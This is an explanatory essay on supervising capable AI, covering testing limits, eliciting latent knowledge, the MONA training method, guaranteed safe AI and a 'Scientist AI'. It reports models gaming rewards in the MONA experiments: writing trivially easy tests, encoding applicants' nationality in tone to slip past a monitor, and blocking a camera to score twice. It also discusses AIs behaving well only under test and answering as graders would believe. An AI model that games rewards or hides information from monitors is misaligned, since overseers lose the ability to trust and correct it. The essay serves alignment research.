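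Every trial relies on an assumption of this kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help, from which one might conclude that it fails less than once per million miles. This conclusion is shaky because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of covering a million miles without failing. It also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

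An AI could also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. And people who want to misuse a system will search for failures that the testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release.

### Is checking easier than finding?

People who hope to supervise an AI more capable than themselves often assume that checking an answer is easier than finding it. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits this assumption well, since an AI had to find it but anyone who knows some algebra can confirm it.

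John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks people generalise too much from problems like that. Computer scientists define the class NP as problems whose solutions are quick to check, so checking is easy within it by definition. Outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. Almost anyone can write a program that stops, but Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a given program will stop.

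Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replies that the assumption comes from everyday experience. It is easier to see that someone has made a tall pile of sand than to make one. If a pile is so close to the required height that only a very precise instrument could measure the difference, one can ask for a taller pile.

Wentworth answers that the serious problems arise when someone is trying to fool the checker. A programmer can stick to methods they understand, but a checker has to evaluate whatever code they are given. Suppose a company hires a contractor to write part of an app and receives a large amount of code. To confirm that the code has no security holes, the company would have to define precisely what counts as a hole, which may take as much work as writing the code. Asking for another version doesn't help if the contractor is good at hiding holes.

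Part of the disagreement disappears if whoever finds an answer must also supply evidence for it. A programmer who claims that a program stops can attach a proof, and a machine can check that proof even though no machine can decide for every program whether it stops. Similarly, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato proved in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* that finding correct statements about what a program does is harder, in a precise sense, than checking statements somebody else has proposed.

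So Christiano is right about claims that people can state exactly, which cover much of mathematics and some of engineering. Wentworth's worry matters more for claims that people can't state exactly, such as "this plan will be good for people." Checking probably also gets harder as the finder becomes more capable. In experiments on mathematics and reasoning problems, language models acting as checkers caught the mistakes of weak models more easily than those of strong ones.

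### When the result itself misleads

Checking a result also assumes that people can see it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of robot arms and trapdoors. The AI considers a sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show afterwards. People can't follow the sequence, so they approve it if the predicted picture shows the diamond in its place.

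But the picture would look the same if a thief had taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera. The AI may have predicted the picture correctly because its internal model includes the screen. In that case the AI knows that the diamond is gone, which people can't tell from the picture. Getting the AI to report such facts is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

The obvious approach is to train the AI to answer questions about the vault by rewarding correct answers when people know the truth. However, two quite different ways of answering would receive the full reward.

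| What happens | What the camera shows | Answer from an AI that reports what it knows | Answer from an AI that reports what people would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty stand | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and leaves a screen | Diamond | Stolen | Safe |

Training that covers only the first two cases favours neither habit. People can stage thefts with screens and add these examples to the training. The AI may then learn to report what these better-informed people would believe, and it will still give the wrong answer when a thief uses a trick they don't know. Extra cameras have the same weakness, since a cleverer thief could fool them all.

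According to the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, the core difficulty is learning to translate between the AI's model of the world and a person's. An AI that represented a vault only as atoms might have nothing in its model that corresponds neatly to the diamond inside it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. Their first result is encouraging: if an AI is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are also true, so rewarding true answers rewards honesty.

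The other two results concern the people or programs that grade the answers. If the graders' mistakes in training follow a pattern the AI can learn, any AI that performs as well as possible under that training will give the graders' answers, including the wrong ones. Even if the graders make no mistakes in training, but would make them in some other situation, no method that judges the AI only by its behaviour can guarantee honesty. This is because an honest AI and one that imitates the graders behave identically in training.

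An engineer might label short programs as correct or faulty and get every label right. An AI trained on those labels might learn to detect real faults, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Nobody would see the difference until the AI checked a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The last theorem rules out only a guarantee, which is less than its title suggests. It doesn't establish how often training will go wrong, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the AI. Mallen and colleagues tried such a method in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023). They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, and found that they could usually still read the right answer from the models' internal activity. But they identified the relevant pattern of activity using questions whose answers they knew. It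 is harder to be sure that the same pattern still indicates the right answer when nobody can check.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes another approach, which is to tell the model during training how good the oversight is, from poor to strong, and then, in use, to ask for the behaviour that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This could draw out knowledge that ordinary training leaves hidden, but it depends on the model correctly extending the pattern to an evaluator better than any in its training.

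### Rewarding steps that people approve in advance

If people can't reliably judge a strange plan, they could try to keep the AI from learning strange plans at all. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for this, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each step by the rewards that follow it. If a baffling first step leads to a high reward ten steps later, training makes that step more likely. An AI can discover a brilliant plan this way, but it can also learn to cheat over several steps, for instance by disabling a sensor early and collecting an undeserved reward later. MONA changes this scoring.

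1. The AI takes a step, such as writing a draft or moving a box.
2. An overseer judges how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without waiting to see where it leads.
3. The AI receives this approval, plus any reward the step earns at once.
4. Training makes the step more or less likely on the basis of that total alone. Rewards for later steps have no effect on it.

ordinary training: score of a step = reward now + expected later rewards

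MONA: score of a step = reward now + overseer's approval

The AI can still learn long plans, but the overseer has to supply the foresight. A step that prepares for a later trick earns no extra reward unless it already looks like a good idea to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its code scored very well on those tests and badly on better ones the researchers had withheld. With MONA, its code scored lower on its own tests and higher on the researchers' tests.

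In the second setting, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training hardly ever mentioned nationality, yet scored higher than anyone could without knowing the applicant's nationality.

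The model trained without MONA had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher with almost no money left over quite favourably. When the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it warned that her extremely low margin needed "careful consideration", and it had learned to reject that application. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

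The third setting was a small grid on which a program had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so a program that first blocked the camera with one box could score twice. In the results Farquhar and colleagues released for one version of this game, the program cheated 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did what the researchers wanted 99.9 percent of the time.

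MONA's overseer in that game was perfect, because the researchers calculated its approval from the behaviour they wanted. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with an overseer trained on examples to tell good steps from cheating. The best resulting program still never cheated, but it pushed one box in as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original. A program that fails this often has little chance to cheat, so the result is weak evidence that an imperfect overseer is safe.

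The overseer also has to approve steps because they look good in advance, not because they turned out well. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the job. The AI soon learned to pass the nationality to the copy through its tone, and the cheating returned.

This rule also explains the loss in performance. Top players thought AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was a blunder, and understood how good it was only after the game. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. An AI trained with MONA could still exceed human ability, because an overseer can often recognise a good plan without being able to invent it. In the terms used earlier, MONA lets the AI learn unforeseen means but discourages unrecognised ones. If the AI explained a step before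 the overseer judged it, an unrecognised means might become acceptable, but the AI would also have more opportunity to mislead the overseer.

MONA does not prevent a trick that fits into one step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests. People therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge, and these may need to get smaller as the AI becomes more capable. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. They thought people could still catch most cheating by watching for it, and that the method wasn't yet worth the loss in performance.

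### Approving an agent without knowing what it will do

Judging every step becomes impractical when an agent takes millions of them. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, people who build an agent for a complicated domain usually have to approve its design without knowing its exact choices. Deep Blue's engineers couldn't list the moves it would make, but they knew how it evaluated positions and that every move would be legal.

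They also knew what it was trying to do. If people could be sure that an AI wanted what they want, they could accept its plans much as a patient accepts a surgeon's. Such an AI would reject harmful means even if nobody had thought to forbid them. But people can't see an AI's goals directly, and asking about them leads back to the problem of the diamond, because an AI that says it means well will earn approval whether or not it does. An AI with good intentions could also make mistakes, as did the surgeons who removed too much tissue while trying to save their patients' lives.

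Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", which relies on proof instead of trust. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves either that the AI will stay within the specification or that its chance of violating it is below some limit. Nobody has to understand how the AI chooses its actions. An AI that designs medicines, for example, might need a proof that its molecules stay below a certain toxicity.

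A proof of this kind covers only the world that the model describes, just as a proof checker verifies only the theorem as stated. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe in the model over n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety is 61 percent over 500 steps and less than 1 percent over 5,000.

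Engineers have written suitable models by hand for aircraft controllers, but nobody could do that for an economy or a human body. Even a perfect model of physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. To account for human behavior, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the plan is safe in every case. This keeps the model readable, but it could rule out many plans that would be harmless in practice.

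They reply to critics who think the world is too complex for such models that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans would itself need an accurate model, so one must be possible. This shows that an accurate model could exist inside an AI, but people would still have to extract and check it, which may be as hard as learning what happened to the diamond.

Dalrymple directs a research programme on these ideas at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA (2025) announced in November that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems for the programme, because general ones were improving faster than it had expected. According to ARIA's revised plan, the programme is building open-source tools that let large groups of AI agents produce formally verified products. This approach is most promising for software, where people can often describe both the system and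 its surroundings exactly.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the guaranteed safe AI proposal, would separate predicting from acting. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world. It would generate theories to explain its data, give each a probability, and use them to answer questions. It could also check another AI's proposed actions, estimating the chance that each would do serious harm and blocking those for which the chance was too high.

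Such a system would consider several theories instead of relying only on the most likely one. Suppose a theory with a probability of 5 percent predicts that the ocean microbe would kill most fish, and all the others predict no harm. The Scientist AI should then report a 5 percent risk, even though its most likely theory predicts that the plan is safe.

People would have to trust that number. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems without goals, so a Scientist AI could learn to give the answers its trainers would believe. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A patient who will otherwise die within weeks may sensibly take a drug with a 5 percent chance of killing him. A guard set to allow that drug would also allow the microbe, so the limit has to be much lower for harm that nobody could undo.
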